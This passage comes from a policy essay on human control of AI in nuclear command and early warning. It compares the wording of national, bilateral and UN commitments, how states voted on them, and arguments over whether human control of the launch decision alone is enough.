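| September 2024 | About 60 states, REAIM blueprint | Same formula as July 2022 | Not binding |
| October 2024 | White House, rules for AI in national security | Forbids using AI to remove the human "in the loop", in the words of the posture review | Instruction to American agencies, which a president can change |
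| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political affirmation, not binding |
| December 2024 | U.S. Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
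| June 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee, as the Arms Control Association reports | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Draft; binding if enacted |

None of these is a treaty. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, has accepted none of them.

American officials dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from the US declaration between February and November 2023. They may have thought it irrelevant to most of the states they wanted to sign, which have no nuclear weapons. But the REAIM blueprint included the same sentence ten months later and was endorsed by a similar group of states, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

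### Which steps the promises cover

The table shows which steps, from detecting a launch to carrying out the president's order, each wording covers on an ordinary reading.

| Wording | Detection | Classification | Assessment | Advice | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Informing and executing" | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Biden–Xi affirmation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
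| Section 1638 | No | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Resolution 80/23, general demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution 80/23, specific bar | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

With its "informing" wording, the posture review promises human involvement in the steps before and after the president's decision. The phrase "decisions by the President" assumes that a human will decide, but the review does not state this. The promise therefore differs from a norm on the launch decision itself, although in practice a government that made it would find an automated launch hard to justify.

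The Biden–Xi affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let software detect a launch, classify it, judge it an attack and recommend a response, and could still say it had kept its word if its president approved the recommendation.

### What the General Assembly demanded

In the first operative paragraph of resolution 80/23, the General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Since the warning system is part of NC3, the demand on its face covers every step from detection to execution. Because of the word "including", it also covers NC3 systems that use no AI, such as an old rule-based tracking program.

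The next paragraph is weaker, with the Assembly only urging nuclear-weapon states that have not yet published policies on NC3 systems that use AI to do so. The policies should affirm that these systems will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The affirmation of control repeats the general demand. The only specific thing the Assembly wants ruled out is AI initiating decisions, which on the most natural reading does not cover the analysis that comes before a decision.

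"Initiate decisions" most likely means "make decisions", but it could also mean starting the process that leads to one, as an alert does when it causes officers to convene a threat conference and call the president. Under the second reading, the ban would also cover automated warning. Nothing else in the resolution suggests that its drafters intended this, and a state that disliked the result could easily adopt the first reading.

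The paragraph has other gaps. States are to report on their policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets them withhold almost anything about a warning system. The resolution also does not define "nuclear-weapon State". In the NPT, the term means only the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the request does not apply to them.

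The resolution also does not define "control" or "oversight". Suppose a squadron commander approves the settings of a false-track filter, reads a monthly report on its errors and can switch it off. The commander arguably controls and oversees the filter but never sees the tracks it removes. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists what control and oversight mean, and how to ensure accountability, among the questions states still have to answer. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained afterwards that it did not address what is specific to ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

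The preamble comes closer to addressing the problems of early warning. The Assembly was concerned that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond. It also warned that AI systems could hallucinate or produce misleading output, possibly leading to accidental nuclear use. But it described automation bias as affecting "training data and algorithmic design", although the term normally refers to people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The preamble therefore treats the bias as a fault in the software, when much of the danger lies in how officers respond to its output.

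Switzerland abstained on that part of the preamble for a different reason. Its delegate said that malfunction and intrusion were general digital risks, not specific to AI, and that the phrasing might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. The criticism is fair for launch procedures, because several people would have to act on a software error before it led to a launch, but it is less convincing if those people all rely on the same faulty information.

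### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mexico led the work on the draft resolution, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, draft, 2025). Mexico tried to make the text easy to accept. Its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that consultations had run since July and that the draft would create no new mechanism, process or cost (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

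The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, but the transcripts suggest it took place on 31 October, and delegations were already explaining their votes on 3 November. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, after the Central African Republic joined the opponents (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

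No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Mennesson and Harjani summarize the reasons that several of them gave. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said that the three could not support a text that ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3. As they said, the preamble does not mention that AI could make warning more accurate, though it does mention benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. States without nuclear weapons made similar criticisms. Switzerland, which voted in favour, said that the resolution could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The omission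 therefore does not by itself explain a vote against.

France and Britain voted against a UN General Assembly resolution whose preamble quotes their policy on "informing and executing". They had promised human control over critical actions, but the resolution demanded control and oversight of entire systems. A government could sincerely support that promise and still not want to answer to the UN for how its warning computers work.

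Russia called the debate premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not first discussed the matter among themselves. China abstained, but Mennesson and Harjani write that its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the resolution dealt only with NC3 and missed other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons. It also said the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their NC3 systems and how much they disclose about them. Disclosure is sensitive for a state with a small arsenal because a published account of its warning procedures could help an enemy defeat them.

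The American vote also reflects a wider opposition to UN rules on AI. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, which the Assembly passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare reports that the United States argued the 2025 resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

In these reported explanations, no state defends letting a machine decide on nuclear use. The votes therefore suggest that the nuclear-armed states do not want the General Assembly to define human control, but they are weak evidence of what those states think of it. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition that these governments expect even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct. Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the search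 for agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

### The diplomatic follow-up in 2026

The NPT review conference was one of three main occasions in 2026 for diplomats to take the subject further. It ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI.

In June, UN members and non-governmental organizations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The meeting was held under a different resolution from 80/23. It was an "informal exchange" on military AI in general, not a negotiation on nuclear command.

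The General Assembly had also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its autumn session. On 19 October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The headline is broader than the quoted remarks, which set a norm only for the launch decision and do not mention warning or assessment. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same belief in human judgement in resolution 80/23 and in a statement India made earlier in the year at the Conference on Disarmament. But India had abstained on the resolution, which suggests that it accepts the principle more readily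 than the Assembly's version of it.

No follow-up resolution or vote on AI in nuclear command appears to be public as of late October 2026.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Section 1638 has two parts that point in somewhat different directions. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that imposes no duty on anyone. In it, Congress says that AI offers opportunities to strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". That could mean protecting the networks from intruders, without letting AI judge what their sensors detect. Congress adds that the military must take care not to expose its most important strategic assets.

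The second part is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists three ways that could happen. AI could affect how the weapons work, affect how crews check that an order is genuine, or weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". These are steps that somebody must deliberately take, such as turning a key. All three examples concern the weapons or what happens after the president has decided.

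A warning system that relied entirely on AI would therefore be consistent with the three examples. Someone could argue that accurate warning is a nuclear safeguard and that the list is only illustrative, but the wording offers little support for that argument. The section also sets no procedure, penalty or reporting duty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. Unlike section 1638, the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House had sought such a ban in 2023, with support from both parties.

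How far the ban would extend depends on what it means to use AI "for" a decision. If it means letting AI make the decision, the ban would not cover warning and advice. If it also means using AI to help a president decide, the ban could apply to a threat display or an intelligence summary that the president saw before giving an order. Courts and agencies would probably prefer the narrower meaning, because the broader one could prohibit much of the software that Congress has been funding.

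Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider restriction in a separate bill on 2 June, which would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The committee did not adopt the ban. Targeting means choosing what American weapons would hit, and it usually comes before the president's decision, because the options in a briefing already contain targets. Her ban would thus cover part of the advice, but not the assessment of whether an attack is under way. Targeting and attack assessment could still overlap, since a planner might target the launch points that warning software has calculated.

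Other parts of the Senate draft might affect early warning more than the nuclear clause does. These provisions, on autonomous weapons and military AI, would require commanders and operators to have enough monitoring data, a way to intervene and a manual fallback. The Pentagon would also have to test systems under realistic conditions and record failures and near misses. If Congress defined the covered systems broadly enough to include missile-warning software, these rules would govern how people check it. The Arms Control Association notes that the office responsible for the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

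The draft was not yet law on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits in it.

### Whether the American promise has narrowed

The American texts seem to narrow over time. In 2022 the government promised to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. By the end of 2024, the president had agreed with China on human control of the decision alone, and Congress had written only about execution. The Senate committee's 2026 draft returned to the decision.

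But these texts have different authors and purposes. In October 2024 the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security still contained the "informing" wording. About three weeks later Biden affirmed the shorter formula with Xi. American policy probably did not change in between, and the shorter formula was more likely what both leaders could accept. China had also not endorsed the REAIM blueprint that September, although it may have had other objections to that document. Section 1638 does not repeal any executive policy either, so the executive branch can keep a broader promise in its own rules than the one Congress put into law.

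There is better evidence of a change in 2025. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly attributes the "informing" wording only to France and Britain, although the United States had issued the 2022 statement with them. The Trump administration may no longer have wanted its name attached to the phrase, or the drafters may have thought one mention of the United States was enough, since they had just cited its affirmation with China.

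American wording has therefore only partly narrowed. The United States has put only narrower wording into statute and into its understanding with China, while the "informing" wording rests on executive documents from the Biden years. No later text in the table withdraws that wording, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration still accepts it. This matters for missile warning because the only American promise that might cover the analysis is also the easiest for a president to abandon.

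### What "critical to informing" could mean

None of the texts defines "critical" or "informing". On the narrowest reading, "informing" a president means telling the president something. The STRATCOM commander gives the briefing, so a human controls the critical action, however the information reached the commander. The United States would meet this standard today, and would still meet it if software did all of the analysis.

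A stricter reading would cover the formal judgements made before the briefing, including the warning teams' confidence report, NORAD's validation of an attack and the decision to call a threat conference. A person would have to make each of them, so software could not issue the report by itself. This reading fits the word "actions" fairly well, since officers already perform these steps under written procedures. It would still allow software to classify the tracks the officers rely on.

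The widest reading would treat a step as critical if an error in it could change what the president is told. That would include the detection threshold, the false-track filter and the matching of radar tracks to satellite tracks. No state could follow this reading literally, because software tests every pixel in every image and no person could approve each result. The three governments also presented the "informing" wording in 2022 as long-standing policy, although software had by then been picking out launches and linking detections for decades. They cannot have meant that a person must approve every such step, unless they had never followed the policy they described.

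A looser version of the wide reading is workable. People could set the detection threshold, approve changes to the filter and recover tracks it had discarded, without reviewing every discarded track. The joint statement's phrase "control and involvement" allows for such supervision, but the posture review's "in the loop", in its usual sense, is harder to reconcile with it.

Whether a step is critical may also depend on the attack. The same infrared software might be one check among several when a missile flies for 30 minutes, but the sole basis for a decision when it flies for 15 and radar confirmation comes too late. Engineers could make a step critical without meaning to, for example by combining infrared and radar data into a single score.

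Strategic warning is even harder to classify under these commitments. A language model's summary of a week of intelligence would inform the officers who judge an ambiguous track, and it might also reach the president. But analysts produce many such summaries, and nobody could say in advance which would matter in a crisis.

No text specifies who should choose between these readings. The joint statement refers to "sovereign decisions", so each government would presumably interpret its own promise. Within a government, the people who write requirements and operating procedures would make much of the choice. The Defense Innovation Unit, for instance, let later users of its software choose how closely people would supervise it. Those users might never see themselves as interpreting nuclear policy, and other states could not tell which reading they had adopted because the procedures are secret.

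Talks on conventional autonomous weapons suggest that states would take a long time to agree on a common reading. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that states have discussed these weapons for more than ten years and still disagree about what counts as one. India, Japan and Singapore treat identifying a target as separate from selecting it, while Britain, Switzerland and others think that selection includes identification. India and Israel have also asked whether human control must extend to a weapon's design and deployment as well as its use. For missile warning, states would similarly have to settle whether identifying an attack is part of deciding how to respond, and whether a person who only helped to design or tune the software has controlled its output.

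## The view that control of the launch decision is enough

Supporters of this view say states should avoid that dispute by promising only that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each country should treat its warning and assessment software as a matter of good engineering, outside the promise. Supporters have mostly defended the view in speeches, interviews and press releases, which leave some of the reasoning unstated.

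### Who holds it

Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, states this view most directly. He also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended in 2021 that the United States restrict the use of AI in decisions about using nuclear weapons. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, he said the common shorthand for that recommendation, "no AI in NC3", is "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and will greatly help early warning, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

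McGuire draws the line there because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and nobody can foresee what would happen if one did. He also argues that automating the decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit, because the American system is set up to handle the "very stressful few minutes" the president would have. He and his colleagues spent considerable time asking what else should definitely stay under human control, and he said that "there isn't anything really clear". His line covers only the first use. Once nuclear weapons have been launched, he expects AI to make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use.

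Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, gave a different reason in the same episode. He said using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision", in which a president must judge how people at home and abroad will respond. If analysis were enough, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. His point suggests a division of labour in which software helps establish what is happening and an elected leader decides what to do.

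Vaddi is more cautious than McGuire and does not argue that a promise about the launch decision is sufficient. He warned that AI could introduce "new failure modes" and said that bad information must not reach the president. He also thinks the phrase "positive human actions" in section 1638 may apply to regional commanders, which would keep people in some of the later decisions that McGuire expects to be delegated. He said McGuire's position is close to the present administration's. A Pentagon spokesperson had recently restated that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrower than the 2022 wording, which included "informing".

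STRATCOM's commanders have expressed a similar view. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a conference in October 2024 that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024)). Some people took this as a call for automated launch. Cotton replied a month later, in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), that he wanted to use the "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". His examples were surveillance data, planning and the status of his own forces. He did not mention judging whether an attack is under way. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has also said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Air Force and Space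 Force officials would accept looser supervision and want humans to be in "or at least on the loop", according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop section 1638, interprets what the law permits in the same way. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while "final authorization" stays with humans. Encode welcomed the section as the first American law on the subject and did not claim that no further rules would be needed. Supporters of the section describe it in different ways. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says that the section requires "meaningful human control" of nuclear weapons, a phrase that does not appear in the policy statement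 the paper quotes.

### Automation without a clear boundary

Computers took over parts of early warning long before machine learning. Sankaran describes SAGE, a network of 24 command centres that the United States began developing in the early 1950s. SAGE used computers to sort radar data and find Soviet bombers, and was meant to supplement "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man". NORAD's later computers automated much of the evaluation of missile threats. Participants in workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI is already used in parts of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

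A promise to keep AI out of assessment would have to define AI. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls it "just another way of programming a computer" and concludes that states could use it wherever the nuclear enterprise already uses computers. If an engineer replaced a hand-coded formula for predicting a rocket's next position with a model trained on recorded launches, nobody would lose control of the prediction, because no person was making it before.

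Lin accepts that machine learning is much harder to explain than conventional software. A rule could use that difference, but the distinction would be a matter of degree. A state could also make a promise about all analysis software, old and new, so that it doesn't have to define AI. Defenders of the narrow view would answer that this promise would be even harder to keep.

### Fewer false alarms and more time

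If a trained classifier mistakes fewer harmless objects for missiles, rejecting it to keep more people involved could make accidental war more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the experts who warn about AI in this field also think it could improve early warning and make detection more consistent. Fewer seem to think AI would be stabilizing overall. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) gives early warning as an example of how AI could strengthen stability, but calls this by far the minority view.

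Sankaran proposes an algorithm that could give reasons to think an alert is false. Developers would train it on past false alerts and system failures, and it would check each new alert from several angles besides the technical one. In 1983 Petrov had little more than a "funny feeling" and his own reasoning to set against the satellite reports. With such a tool, an officer in his position might have evidence to show a superior. The tool would not replace anyone in the chain of command, so people who want wider human control would probably find it the easiest use of AI to accept.

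The argument about time is that the president has longer to think if software detects and assesses an attack sooner. Vaddi said that even if people take only a few minutes longer than a machine, "those few minutes matter a lot". If software saved one minute of the assessment in Blair's timetable and officers left that whole minute to the president, he or she would have eight minutes instead of seven to respond to missiles from Russia. For missiles with a 15-minute flight, the president would have about two minutes instead of one.

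But much of the delay is physical, because satellites and radars need time to observe the missile. Sankaran expected AI to bring perhaps only incremental improvements in speed and quality to an already fast system.

STRATCOM's commanders describe larger time savings at other stages. Cotton said he would like to offer a president options within "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours". That must refer to a crisis before launch or a war already in progress, because no president has hours once missiles are on their way. Correll said AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, which would help with strategic warning.

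In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) also thinks AI could give leaders more time and reduce close calls, but warns that states might use it to respond faster instead.

### A promise that rivals can accept

A short promise is easier to negotiate. According to Vaddi, the United States worked for a couple of years to get China to make a statement like the American one, and the result was "much simpler" and "less expansive". He would not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win in arms control between the two countries "when you get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting". McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

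Cotton said in August 2024 that American forces prohibit AI from authorizing nuclear use, but that China and Russia might not (The Washington Times, 2024). Three months later, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's wider demand.

The narrow promise is also easy to understand. A general in Beijing and a voter in Ohio would both know what it means for a human to decide on nuclear use, without knowing how a false-track filter works. The promise addresses the outcome people fear most, a machine starting a nuclear war. If a government openly let a machine make the decision, nobody could dispute that it had broken the promise.

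The argument is weaker for Russia, which has accepted neither version. McGuire believes that Russia is the only country with an automated system for nuclear decisions, and that it built the system because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order. If so, Russia may have the most reason to refuse even the narrow promise.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. Vaddi said that putting the US–China statement into practice would require knowing how each military is integrating AI, which is "obviously a well-kept secret". The short wording helps states agree on what they have promised, but it does not help them check whether the promise is being kept.

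### The trouble with a wider promise

Defenders of the narrow view can argue that a promise to keep analysis under human control rules out indispensable software if it means that a person must approve each result. If general supervision is enough, they can add, almost any system complies and the promise changes nothing.

This also answers an objection to the argument about false alarms. A critic may say that a wider norm would only require people to supervise a good classifier, not ban it. The defender would ask how much supervision is enough. If people had to review every rejected track, the classifier would no longer save labour, while a lighter check might satisfy the promise without giving anyone control over a particular warning.

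McGuire comes close to this argument. He says that more automation in weapon systems is inevitable and, because it will bring a military advantage, he finds it reasonable that defence officials are uncomfortable drawing red lines anywhere beyond the launch decision. Correll has said that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI, including for sensing and analysis, could gain a "possibly existential advantage". If they are right, a government that took a broad promise of human control seriously would give up a valuable advantage without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

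Lin concludes on technical grounds that an international agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what a computer is doing. Even inspectors inside the building would have to examine the code actually running on the computer, and a determined government could disguise its purpose.

Lin does not hold the narrow view, however. He thinks existing promises "do not go far enough" because they do not explain what the human in the loop should do. His doubts about verification would also apply to a ban on automated launch, so they are a stronger reason not to rely on treaties in general than to prefer the narrow promise to a wider one.

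### Three premises

The view depends on three claims, one of which is that the human who makes the decision can reject a wrong assessment. If the president has no realistic way to doubt a report of two hundred incoming missiles, control of the decision gives little control over the outcome. Vaddi said that nuclear-armed states have worked to build systems that do not rely on a single person to stop a war by refusing to act, as happens in some Cold War stories. On his account, people at several levels, not only the president, could catch the error.

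The view also assumes that AI lowers the error rate in attack assessment. The rate would have to fall in the rare cases that matter most, and the software must not reduce false alarms by missing more real attacks.

The remaining claim is that nobody can define human control over analysis in a way that is both useful and workable. If somebody could, a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision might still be worth having, but it would be harder to argue that the promise is enough.

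Strength in one of the first two claims can partly offset weakness in the other. If officers reliably catch mistakes, the software can be less accurate, and if the software is almost never wrong, it matters less that officers seldom overrule it. The view is weakest if the software makes serious errors and officers accept them.

### What its holders concede

Most of these officials also want safeguards on analysis. Cotton said he was probably one of the first heads of a major American command to issue a formal document on how his staff may use AI. He also called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Indirect integration could include a situation close to what critics of the narrow view fear, in which a language model's summary shapes an officer's assessment even though the model has no formal role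 in the decision.

Correll made more specific commitments in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He promised rigorous oversight of the warning and attack assessment system, including operational certification and "comprehensive end-to-end testing". He also supported adding data from less traditional sensors to make warnings more accurate. These answers concern the warning system in general, so the testing would presumably cover any AI in it.

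People who do not think control of the final decision is enough have proposed other safeguards. Higgins wants leaders always to be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. One suggestion is to run several algorithms trained on different data, so that a flaw in one dataset does not affect them all. A government could adopt each of these measures without making an international commitment.

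Lin offers a more systematic way for a country to limit its own use of AI. He considers an application less risky if mistakes would do little harm, similar products exist commercially, people have time to review the output, and developers can test it against known facts. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if someone can limit the damage when it fails. Developers could test a false-track filter well against records of past tracks, and the rest of the system might work without it if operators can still see the tracks it rejects. But its mistakes could do serious harm, and people would have little time to review its output during an attack. By these criteria, it would need to be designed and used with much more care than a program that predicts when a missile part will wear out.

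Leaving such choices to each military has practical advantages. Engineers can update a standard as the technology changes, and the military can keep it secret so that an enemy does not learn how the warning system works. But the next commander can relax the standard, and other countries would have no way of knowing.

McGuire wants American systems to be secure, safe and reliable. He also wants "some kind of global architecture" to encourage other countries to meet similar standards, because an accident in a rival's system would be very bad for the United States. He would probably also accept a second bright line, for the foreseeable future, against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. That line would not cover warning software, but shared reliability standards might.

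## The views that a human at the launch decision is not enough

Critics of the narrow promise mostly agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they doubt that this achieves much if the person has only a few minutes and a single assessment to go on. Some would extend human control to the analysis behind the decision. Others would keep AI out of that analysis, or change the nuclear postures that leave leaders so little time. A guest on a Lawfare podcast said that several former STRATCOM commanders were adamant about keeping a human in the loop, but that "that isn't really the issue", because AI is entering threat identification and decision support.

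### Extending human control to the analysis

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI could influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. She calls questions of human control "insufficient" because it is unclear what would count as meaningful control if leaders relied on assessments produced by AI. She adds that AI might speed up events so much that leaders would need it to keep pace. She proposes a regular independent review of nuclear systems that takes AI into account.

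Suppose officers tell a president, with high confidence, that two hundred missiles are heading for American silos. The president may still refuse to retaliate, but whoever produced that report has done more than anyone else to determine that decision. The argument is even stronger for a missed attack. If a filter wrongly discards the tracks of real missiles, nobody calls the president, who then never gets to decide whether to launch.

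Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that governments treat the launch decision as part of a longer process. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 includes receiving data on ballistic missile launches among the steps that bear on nuclear use. In India, only a political council can authorize use, but an executive council provides the information for its decision. A promise of human control that covered only the political council would leave out the people who inform it. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions "critical to informing" a decision must stay under human control. They recommend working this out separately for each function of nuclear command.

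Official wording gives this view some support. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes two national reports for the 2026 NPT review conference. It is a speech that Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, gave to a July meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy. The United States said it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The Trump administration therefore appears to have kept "informing" from the earlier US wording, though the quoted sentence does not include the phrase "all actions critical to". Russia reported that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". This covers more than the launch decision, but Russia was describing its practice and did not say how it applies to warning.

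In their War on the Rocks article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) agree that the usual promise to keep a human at the launch decision leaves most of the danger unaddressed. They write that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which a computer seizes control of nuclear weapons as in the *Terminator* films, "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". They worry more about problems that can occur even with a human in the loop: errors that spread unnoticed through connected systems, software that works faster than people can supervise it, and operators who trust it too much or too little.

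They treat the human check as one barrier among several, each of which sometimes fails. In their example, an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may compare it with the original sensor readings, but if both fail, the false threat goes on to the people who recommend a response. If, for illustration, a system reported one false threat a year and each of these two barriers independently missed one in a hundred, the chance of a false threat reaching leaders would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. To stay under that limit, leaders would have to reject at least 999 of every 1,000 false threats that reached them.

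Saltini and Pan agree with this view of the problem but only with part of the proposed solution. They want states to limit the risk of the whole system, with or without AI, and to choose whatever combination of software and people meets that limit. They think a rule requiring a human in the loop gives false comfort if nobody knows how much it lowers the risk.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that AI in early warning would save time once people had checked its output, but they do not reject it outright. They conclude that states should extend "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, to software that only advises. People must be able to judge whether the software's reports are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, weigh the likely consequences and reject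 its advice. To achieve this, they propose displays designed around human limits, clear responsibility at each stage and training that makes operators sceptical. They would like a treaty to require all this but would accept national doctrine and military manuals instead.

Amoroso and colleagues also argue that leaders need some way to test a warning in order to act lawfully as well as safely. International law lets a state defend itself against an armed attack if force is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers still debate whether it can also justify putative self-defence, in which a government strikes because it honestly but mistakenly believes it is under attack. Most of that debate has been about cyberattacks, but Amoroso and colleagues think the problem is more troubling for nuclear warning because the consequences would be catastrophic.

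Advisers have always shaped presidents' choices, and no president has been able to check infrared data personally, as Garwin complained of the older system. Someone who prefers the narrow promise could argue that if relying on others' analysis means losing control, presidents never had control. This is a fair point about presidents, but it applies less to the officers below them. An officer can ask a colleague how he knows that an object is a missile and can judge the answer, while a trained classifier may give a confidence score with no reason that anyone can examine. Control over analysis is therefore a matter of degree, so it is hard to promise, but it is still important.

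Officials from some states without nuclear weapons have a different objection. Su and colleagues report that these officials feared, in closed meetings, that stressing human control might legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the United States dropped its sentence on nuclear weapons from the 2023 declaration on military AI for this reason. A commitment that added detailed rules for how people should assess an attack before retaliating might worry these officials even more.

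### Keeping AI out of attack assessment

Few people have publicly called for keeping AI out of missile warning altogether. The clearest case for it is *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher 2025), a Foreign Affairs article that lists early warning and nuclear command among the areas that "should be off-limits for AI". Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would limit AI and automation in nuclear command to cybersecurity, business processes and simple tasks, such as making sure backup power comes on.

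Dumbacher's main reason is a shortage of data. The best AI systems learn from comprehensive, cross-checked data, which nobody has for nuclear attacks because there have been none since 1945. Developers would have to use missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. The resulting system might report an attack that was not happening, and its users might not be able to tell why. She adds that people with average knowledge of AI tend to defer to its output.

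She also worries about deepfakes, convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Officials who receive a warning may check foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media for context, as well as sensor data. A fake video could make a leader mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. If AI also interpreted the sensor data, AI errors could affect both the warning and the information that officials use to check it. This may be the best argument for exclusion, because it holds even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do, as long as the mistakes coincide.

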